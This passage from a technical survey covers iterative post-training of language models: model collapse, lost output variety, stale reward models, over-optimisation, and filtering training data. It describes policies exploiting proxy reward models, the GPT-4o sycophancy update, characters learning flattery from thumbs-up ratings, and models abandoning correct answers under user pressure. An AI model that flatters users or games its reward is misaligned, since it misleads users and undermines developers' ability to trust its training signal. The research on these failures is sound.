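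In a related result, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model's KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded, but their proof requires selected answers to make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates for each selection. With ten candidates, the limit is 10%. This condition is probably much stricter than necessary. In their experiment, selected pictures made up a third of the training data, each chosen from 20 candidates, and the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

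The proofs hold whether the "original data" comes from people or is sampled from the model as it was before the first round, which most developers can easily save.

Meta trained the third version of Llama 2's preference-tuned line only on the best-scored answers from the second. Meta noticed from reading outputs that the new version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems. From then on, it also included the best answers from all earlier versions in the training data, and it reported a considerable improvement but gave no figures. Meta attributed the original problem to forgetting. It's also possible that the second version's top-scored answers contained few good rhymes because the reward model gave little weight to rhyme.

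Assuming a fixed reward is also unrealistic, since people get used to what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. With selected data alone, the system can settle on any single type of output, depending on where the model and the users started. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them, and cats became dominant when users initially preferred cats. When 90% of each training set was real pictures, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point.

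The experiments provide little evidence about the drift itself, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round and less than a fifth of the way in total. Fixed preferences would have produced nearly the same takeover. With the experiments' settings, the mathematical guarantee would apply only if selected data made up less than about one part in ten billion of the training set, but the stable runs used 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their proof describe the worst case.

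Their most practical result is about which original data to add. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of these four classes were expensive to collect.

| Real data added | Share of training set | Cost | Shares of the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
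| Chosen for the purpose | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The simple floor explains these numbers well. When half the data is real and spread evenly over ten classes, each class is guaranteed only 5% of the total. When only a third is real, guaranteeing a class 8% of the total takes about 24% of the real pictures, so four protected classes use nearly all of them. A developer of a language model could do the same by reserving each round's human-written data for the skills that selection tends to remove, and using the model's own answers for common requests.

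### The dispute over model collapse

Even without selection, a model that trains on its own output can lose rare kinds of answer by chance. If one kind makes up 1% of the model's output and the next training set contains 100 samples, it has a 37% chance of not appearing. Once it is gone, the model's later output can't bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known as model collapse. In their set-up, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), each generation trains on data from the one before, and information about the real data gradually disappears.

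Others replied that this set-up is unrealistic. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models don't collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. The paper points out that researchers use the term for at least four things: error that grows without limit, collapse to one or a few kinds of output, collapse to uniformity, and quirks from earlier models being amplified.

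Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the experiments. According to the summary of earlier work in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes over time. Results for mixtures of real and synthetic data are also less consistent than either camp suggests. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists studies in which a small proportion of synthetic data did significant damage, others in which real data reduced or prevented collapse, and some in which synthetic data helped.

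Most of this research leaves out selection, which is the question that matters for post-training. The accumulation study left human filtering of generated data to later work. Its result can't be assumed to hold for filtered data, because selection shifts the distribution in the same direction each time, while random losses have no consistent direction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) models repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that a biased estimate speeds up collapse. A filter that favours one kind of correct answer over another introduces such a bias.

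A filter can also protect a model from collapse. If it removed exactly the samples that misrepresent the real data, repeated training could continue indefinitely without collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows how this ideal fails when the filter's builders have only a small, narrow collection of real data to compare against. The filter then keeps whatever resembles that collection and removes the variety that repeated training needs. For a language model, this could happen if a developer tuned a judge on English office tasks and then used it to filter all the training data.

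Real data offers less protection when some of the people selecting the generated data are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real pictures with generated ones that an attacker had helped to select. The real pictures moved the model back towards the true distribution, but a limited number wasn't enough to cancel the attack.

Training from scratch on only the previous model's output, the worst case in this literature, is rare in post-training. Developers usually start from a model pre-trained mostly on human text, use at least some prompts written by people, and check some answers against tests or answer keys. A gradual narrowing of the training data towards the kinds of examples the filters keep seems a more realistic danger than outright collapse.

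### Training on a model's own answers at Meta

Meta's Llama 3 models show why selection is necessary. The smaller models improved a great deal when they trained on coding data from a larger, better model. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, had no better model in the family to learn from, and training on its own unchecked coding answers did not help.

SFT theory predicts that when a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers, the updates cancel out on average, because the model already gives those answers the probabilities they were sampled with. Only sampling noise and any mistakes in the sample remain. Meta got useful data from its model by running the code and keeping only the dialogues that passed every check. The parser and the tests added information about which answers were right that wasn't in the model's own probabilities. Meta doesn't say how much the checked data improved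 the model.

A verifier can measure correctness precisely, but a conversational reward model's score depends on many features at once, and even features missing from its input may change. Nie and colleagues wanted to stop their characters from using more and more emojis, so they deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL.

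Nie and colleagues attribute the emoji use to the conversation history, since a model tends to copy the style of earlier turns and many of the conversations in the RL prompts already contained emojis. This explains where the emoji use came from, but not quite why it grew during training. The covariance formula suggests one possible reason. If answers with emojis also tend to be warmer or more enthusiastic, and the reward model scores warmth highly, then it will favour those answers even with the emojis removed. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because they don't report a run in which they also removed emojis from the prompts.

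Both explanations could matter over several rounds. The prompts for each new version came from real conversations with earlier versions, so one model's emojis end up in the conversation history that the next model imitates. Training the reward model on perfectly balanced pairs wouldn't prevent this. Nie and colleagues now clean the prompts too.

### How much variety post-training removes

The best recent measurements of lost variety come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They took 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, saved at different stages of training, and had each one write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. They measured variety as the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings, so answers that say the same thing in different words count as nearly identical. For the reasoning model, they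 compared only the final answers.

| Model | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Non-reasoning model | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL straight from the base model | no SFT | no DPO | −7% | 93% |

The base model's 16 answers contained the equivalent of 3.4 different answers, compared with about 1.8 for the fully trained models. This loss of variety is easy to miss because the wording stayed as varied or became more so. On a story-writing task, the reasoning model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

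Both main models went through SFT, DPO and RL in the same order, but they lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the reasoning model's SFT answers came from just two models, while the non-reasoning model's came from a wider range of sources. The non-reasoning model started from the reasoning model's SFT version and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in length, format and subject, and nobody trained a model on the same prompts with answers from more models.

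The late clean-up of Olmo 3's SFT data removed less than 1% of the examples and shifted the training distribution by about 0.006 nats, so removing examples can't be the main cause of the change. Choosing two models to write nearly all the answers was a far stronger form of selection, although it wouldn't appear in a count of removed examples.

Losing some of this variety is an improvement, because a base model's answers to a maths problem differ partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among the correct answers alone. On MBPP, the set of short Python problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from eliminating mistakes. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, 83% remained, so most of the loss was in the variety of correct answers.

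On open-ended tasks, the loss of variety comes with a gain in quality. A judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with RL kept almost all of their variety in story writing but won only about half of the comparisons, so their stories were no better than the base model's. The loss is harder to justify on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, the reasoning model lost 78% of the base model's variety.

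Asking the reasoning model to answer without thinking first didn't restore any variety on most tasks and made it less accurate on hard ones. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, can help to some extent. For Llama 2, Meta found that the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers rose to between 1.2 and 1.3 after preference training, and had to adjust the temperature as training went on. Every later round needs variety, because selection can only improve a model whose answers differ in quality.

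## Why preference data goes out of date between rounds

A reward model can become less accurate during training even if people's preferences never change, because training changes the answers it has to score. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, including kinds that the early policy almost never wrote. The reward model has to score these using patterns it learned from the old answers, and some of those patterns no longer hold. Further training favours the highest-scoring answers, which include many that the reward model overrates, so its errors don't average out. Most of the mathematics of repeated selection leaves this out because it assumes that the reward stays fixed.

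Suppose the early policy's answers are between 50 and 150 words long, and people prefer the longer ones because the shorter ones leave things out. The reward model learns that longer is better. Later the policy writes 400-word answers that people find tedious. The old labels are still correct, but they don't cover this mistake because no pair in the data contains an answer that is too long.

### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

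*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described this problem in an early experiment on training language models from human comparisons. The team used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and collected labels in two ways. Offline, people judged only the original model's answers. Online, people kept judging the current policy's answers during RL, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelling was fastest at the start, so three quarters of the additional labels had arrived by the halfway point.

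With 60,000 labels for each method, people preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The two methods did about equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, with 5,000 labels each. Cheerfulness is probably easy to recognise even in unfamiliar text, while a summary can go wrong in many ways that didn't appear in the original model's summaries. The team warned that results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact size of the online model's advantage is uncertain.

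Fresh labels didn't correct the labellers' own mistakes. The online policy learned to copy whole sentences from the text it was summarising, and labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Continuous labelling made this hard to catch, because the reward model could train on a careless labeller's choices before anyone had checked them. The team therefore recommended labelling a batch, training the reward model, freezing it while training the policy, then sampling from the new policy and labelling again.

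Before training each new version of Llama 2's preference-tuned model, Meta collected comparisons between answers from the latest existing version. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions and 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. Meta kept the older comparisons and some open datasets in the reward model's training data, partly to make the reward model harder to exploit.

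### Why later labels are less informative

Over those 14 batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the model improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better answer 88% of the time if its score is 2 points higher, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5 points higher. With the smaller gap, it takes at least ten times as many labels to establish which answer is better with the same confidence. If the share of clear pairs falls from 60% to 30%, a developer who drops close pairs must also collect twice as many pairs to end up with the same number of usable ones.

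Meta tried to keep the answers in each pair distinct. For Llama 2, it sampled them from two variants of the model at different temperatures, and it asked annotators to move from simple prompts to more complex ones. For Llama 3, it compared models that could differ in their data and training methods, and made the prompts harder after each round. A good model is more likely to fail on harder prompts. Using a wider range of models also makes the differences between answers clearer, but fewer of the answers come from the policy the developer is about to train.

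### Retraining the reward model for Meta's AI characters

The most detailed measurements come from the model behind Meta's AI characters, which went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Nie and colleagues tested reward models from four dates on preference pairs from each of four batches. For the "static" pairs, annotators judged the last answer in an existing conversation. For the "interactive" pairs, they chatted with a character and judged its answers as they went.

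| Reward model's data up to | September, static | October, static | November, static | December, static | December, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 66.9% |

The reward model trained on data up to November was 54.6% accurate on December's interactive pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the December data raised accuracy to 66.9%. Training on newer data did little harm to accuracy on older batches, and the December model was slightly more accurate on September's static pairs than the September model had been. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly unchanged, so that labels from different months didn't contradict each other.

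In the table, the September model did about as badly on October's static pairs as on December's. If drift in the policy were the whole explanation, accuracy should have kept falling, because the policy had presumably moved further by December. Pairs from one batch may also share characters, topics or annotators, which would help any reward model trained on that batch. These results show a clear need to retrain, but they don't show how much of the drop came from changes in the policy.

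### Old prompts

In RL, prompts can go out of date as well as the reward model, even though the policy writes fresh answers. A prompt for a chat model is the conversation so far, which includes replies from the model used at the time. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest model and one from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, training on the newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth.

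The newer conversations may also have differed in other ways, such as which characters were popular, so the gain may not come entirely from the policy's own replies. Even so, collecting recent prompts requires no new labels, so it is one of the easier ways to keep training data up to date.

Breadth is the average share of the test period on which a user engaged, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Neither measures whether users benefited from their conversations, so the improvements in engagement that Nie and colleagues report mean only that people used the product more. Someone might talk longer to a character that flatters them or makes them reluctant to leave. Depth can also rise when casual users stop coming, because the average then covers only the more committed ones.

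### Over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Consulting people at every step is too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the scores from both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and, with enough optimisation, fell.

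The curves have simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is approximately

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

RL: d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from following the proxy, and the second is the growing loss from its errors. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score in RL peaks at a gain of 1.36, when the policy has moved 7.4 nats. By 55 nats the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies and more labels gave better curves. In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance, and worked much like stopping early.

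The RL formula also suggests why it helps to work in rounds. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

Each extra round adds to the gain because each reward model only has to score answers fairly close to those it was trained on. In the example above, four reward models would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24 at the same distance. This assumes that the distances can simply be added and that each new reward model is as good as the first. The second assumption is doubtful with human labels, because later pairs are closer and harder to judge.

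DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and others found that as models trained with DPO and similar methods moved away from their starting point, their quality also rose and then fell, often before the first pass through the data ended.

The AI characters show signs of over-optimisation even in versions that did well. Before the public launch, people preferred each new version to the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model scored it higher in 53.6% to 57.6%. Errors unrelated to which version wrote an answer would have pulled the reward model's figures closer to 50% than people's. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different conversations, but it suggests that part of each gain in score came from something people didn't value.

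Version 12 beat the previous version on 70.7% of prompts according to the reward model for user traffic, but on only 43.7% according to the one for internal traffic. Nie and colleagues attribute the two figures to different reward models in one place and to different sets of prompts in another. In a week-long test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had begun producing responses that the reward model scored unreliably. They also mention version 12 as a reason not to use predicted user reactions directly as a reward in RL, so the choice of reward may have contributed to the failure, along with the strength of the optimisation.

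### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and small user tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

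Old data was not the main problem here, since OpenAI had tried to incorporate fresher data in the same update. New ratings can keep a reward signal close to current conversations, but they don't help if people reward the wrong thing. The account contains no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up ratings can encourage flattery. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict the ratings learned to favour such language. Users also rarely rated a useful clarifying question but did rate the full answer that followed, which favoured long answers over questions. They therefore used the predicted ratings only as an additional score when choosing answers for rejection sampling.

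### Reusing old pairs in DPO

When a developer reuses old pairs in DPO, much of the training can go into suppressing errors that the policy no longer makes. Suppose the policy used to answer 289 often in the problem whose right answer is 476, but now does so only once in a million tries. DPO can still lower its loss by making 289 a thousand times less likely, though no user would notice the change. With β = 0.1, this widens the implicit reward gap by 0.69, as much as making the right answer a thousand times more likely would.

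DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. For Llama 3, Meta added a small term to the loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer, partly to prevent this.

In iterative DPO, the developer usually makes the latest policy the new reference model at the start of each round. This resets every implicit reward to zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair that the policy had already ranked correctly by a reward margin of 2, and whose weight had fallen to 0.12, now counts about four times as much. The reset is harmless if the pairs are new, but if they are old, the model trains again on preferences it has already learned.

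Moving the reference also weakens the KL penalty, just as repeated selection does. If the reward stays the same and training reaches its optimum in each round, T rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by T, so a slight preference for long answers in the reward model has a stronger effect with every round. A fixed reference keeps the optimum where it was after the first round, which would stop this drift but also limit real improvement. As a compromise, Nie and colleagues used a moving average of the initial model and later ones as the reference in their RL stage.

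### Growing answer length

Length is the best documented example of such drift. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first compared sources of answers in a single round of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model PairRM ranked all the answers. The trained model's responses averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the training answers and 2,198 when the model had written its own.

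The model's own answers also gave better results. The ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%. Most of the gain in the ordinary win rate may therefore have come from the judge's preference for long answers.

Splitting the same amount of data over more rounds, with new answers and a new reference each time, improved the scores further and made the responses even longer. Shen and colleagues think this happens partly because a model's own answers are so similar. The chosen and rejected answers had a similarity score of 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 when other models wrote them, where 1 means the same meaning. When the answers are so similar, PairRM has to rank them mostly by small differences, and length is an easy one to detect.

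Their remedy changes the DPO loss to require a wider margin when the reference model already assigns the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and a narrower margin otherwise. They also add a term that keeps the chosen answer's probability up, much as Meta did. Because longer answers usually have lower total probability, the margin change gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is shorter, so it works partly as an indirect length penalty.

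After several rounds on Llama 3 8B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, an earlier iterative method, and its responses were slightly shorter. On the Mistral model, the advantage was only 1.1 points, and the responses were 12% longer than SPPO's. Shen and colleagues tested changes to the loss and left accounting for length when choosing the pairs to later work.

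### When answers from a stronger model still win

Sampling from the current policy keeps preference data up to date but limits it to what the policy can write. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off between freshness and quality. Pairs from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5 72B, improved a lightly post-trained Mistral model more than pairs of its own answers did. Models that had already been thoroughly post-trained improved more from pairs of their own answers.

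They then tried a mixture, in which the stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of an answer and the policy writes the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Consistency measures how probable the text is under the policy, with values near 1 for text the policy could easily have written.

| Who wrote both answers in each pair | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma: average reward | Gemma: consistency |
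|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.9% | 65.8% | 0.151 | 0.54 |
| The policy | 48.1% | 68.4% | 0.147 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 72B for the opening, then the policy | 50.6% | 71.9% | 0.150 | 0.90 |

Supplying the first few words of Gemma's answers closed three quarters of its reward gap with the stronger model, with almost no loss of consistency. These words can also determine whether the policy answers at all. In one example, the policy declined to describe a specific event, but wrote a detailed account when it had to continue from "A few years ago". The reward model scored the account higher, though a developer would want to check that it isn't invented.

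Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their own method but used settings recommended in earlier work for the runs on the policy's own answers. The choice of stronger model also mattered a great deal. With pairs written by another large model, Athene 70B, Gemma's win rate was 57.2%, more than 11 points below the result with its own answers. With openings from Athene, it was 70.1%.

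Off-policy pairs probably need a clear contrast in quality to make up for being unlike the policy's own outputs. Wang and colleagues got weak results from off-policy pairs in which both answers came from the same strong model. Olmo 3 improved through DPO on pairs that other models had written, but Ai2 had paired answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one.

### How the remedies compare

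New human labels in each round are the most direct remedy. They restored the accuracy of the AI characters' reward model, and in the experiment with GPT-2 they also improved the summaries. However, they are expensive and repeat any mistakes the labellers make consistently.

For Llama 3, Meta trained each round's reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. A reward model benefits from a wide range of answers, including old mistakes that the policy might make again. The results for the AI characters also suggest that old pairs do the model little harm. DPO changes the policy directly, so pairs that no longer resemble the policy's answers waste part of the training. Meta published no comparison with DPO on all the data, so the benefit of favoring recent batches is unknown.

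Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update both models without any new human labels. Each cycle has two steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst, with the previous policy as the reference.
2. The old and new policies answer another set of prompts. The reward model then trains on these pairs, with the new policy's answer always marked as the better one.

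Starting from Llama 3 8B, the new method reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, although it trained the policy on all the prompts and the new method used only two thirds of them. The reward model's average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 84.7 to 87.0, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose by more than nine points.

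The method's obvious weakness is that it assumes the newer policy's answers are better. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, for example by writing longer answers, the new pairs will train the reward model to reward length even more. Shi and colleagues drop pairs in which the existing reward model scores the older answer much higher, but this can't catch mislabelled pairs when the reward model makes the same mistake. They acknowledge that over-optimisation may still occur if the cycles continue indefinitely.

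The best evidence that the reward model improved comes from using it to train a different policy, a Mistral model whose answers were not used in the updates. The Mistral model's win rate was 46.8% when trained with the updated reward model and 42.0% with the original.

A developer can also limit how much the reward may rise in each round. After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided to keep a new version's win rate, as measured by the reward model, below 65% and preferably near 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. Shi and colleagues set a minimum instead, and stop training when the new policy's win rate, also measured by the reward model, is below 60%. Together, the two rules would leave only the range from 60% to 65%.

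The 65% limit is based on a single clear failure, and the team changed other things afterwards, including the annotation guidelines and the data mix. The curves from 2022 also suggest that a safe limit depends on the reward model, so 65% may not suit another developer. A large disagreement between two reward models may be a more useful warning. For Llama 2, Meta checked for this with a second reward model trained on various open datasets, and saw no divergence from its main ones. It also had both the old and the new model write answers for the next batch of human comparisons, so the labels used to update the reward model also showed whether people preferred the new model.

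## Unwanted behaviours that filtering examples does and does not remove

Comparing a new model's answers with an old one's shows whether people prefer the new model overall, but not which training examples caused an unwanted behaviour or whether removing them would fix it. Developers have largely eliminated some behaviours by tracing them to particular examples and removing those examples. Other behaviours persisted after researchers removed the examples that seemed most responsible.

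### A habit with a visible source

Habits that involve particular words are the easiest to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for that personality favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and many examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data contained the words.

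OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, after finding that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress the habit. It published no test that separates the effect of filtering from the effect of removing the reward.

### Persona vectors

A word search can't find examples that encourage flattery or malice in varied wording. Persona vectors, from a 2025 Anthropic paper by Runjin Chen and others, instead use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The model answers questions under prompts that tell it to show a trait, then under prompts that tell it to suppress it. The persona vector is the average activation in the first case minus the average in the second. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and others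 extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and showed that these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality.

To score a training example, the method compares the stored answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have written itself:

score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

where a is the activation at a chosen layer. A high score means that training on the example should push the model towards the trait. The subtraction matters because an answer the model would have given anyway changes it little.

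In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score as a filter, along with a faster version that leaves out y′ and two slower methods based on gradients. They built four SFT sets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally made the retrained model much less "evil", as graded by a model judge. The two vector scores were less reliable when the training data looked unlike the behaviour. On maths problems with deliberate mistakes, the faster one sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely.

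They also tried the filters on OASST1, a public set of human-written conversations. Training on all the English data raised a Qwen2 7B model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the safest 5%, chosen with the faster score, gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data. The faster score took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 20 minutes for the gradient methods.

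A persona vector can detect only a trait that someone thought to measure. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) scored training texts about seven false facts using vectors for eight bad traits. The texts that made the model misaligned scored higher on sycophancy for every fact, but they didn't score higher on evil, so a developer who screened for evil alone would have missed them.

### Starting from the change in behaviour

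In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri start from a behaviour that has already appeared. After DPO, Olmo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, provided the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The method finds the pairs responsible in four steps:

1. Collect 150 such requests, with the refusal from the SFT model and the harmful answer from the DPO model.
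2. Run both answers through the SFT model and subtract the average activation for the refusal from that for the harmful answer. The mean of these differences is the probe.
3. For each preference pair, subtract the rejected answer's average activation from the chosen answer's.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful response rate by 63%, without hurting scores on maths, instruction following or needless refusals. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly lowered the maths score. Removing all data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote the answers cut it by 84%. Once trained, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a model judge. Both alternatives reduced the behaviour less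 when used to remove the same number of pairs.

In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused, which explains why filtering worked. A person reading those pairs could have seen the problem.

These methods are better tested on fixed datasets than in RL. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that gradient-based attribution is largely untested as a way to find the answers that led to a behaviour in online RL.

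### Broad habits that survive filtering

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on a problem with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on this mix made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible.

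| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The activation method removed fewer bad examples than the gradient method but halved the rate of misaligned answers, so some bad examples probably do much more harm than others.

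The same methods mostly failed on ordinary SFT data. Rosser and Lee trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on about 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's reasoning SFT data and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest for a behaviour generally reduced it no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model validate feelings any less. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce bold formatting either.

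Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and adding the top-ranked examples to a set of coding problems brought it back.

Training on coding problems alone produced the other six habits to some degree. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that the model had already learned most of them as part of an assistant character, and that almost any SFT data brings that character out. The last part of Olmo 3's pre-training included plenty of assistant-style text, which fits this explanation. Filtering might work better in a full training run, since Rosser and Lee trained a small add-on to the model's weights on about 1% of the SFT data, and only 49% of the trained model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies.

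### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious behaviour, giving up a right answer under pressure. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU correctly, and the user then objects. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study could answer, and averaged the rate over 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to a textbook. They also tried six objections that name a particular wrong answer, but left these out of the main rate.

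| Olmo 3 7B after | No wrong answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| SFT and DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| SFT and DPO, delta learning pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| SFT and DPO, pairs picked by GPT-4.1 only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |

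The rate at which the model gave in to users' objections rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage. The rise appears only when the user doesn't suggest an answer, because the SFT model already gave in almost every time the user suggested one. Even among the 11 main objections, the DPO model's rate ranged from 0% to 92%, so the average depends heavily on which objections are used.

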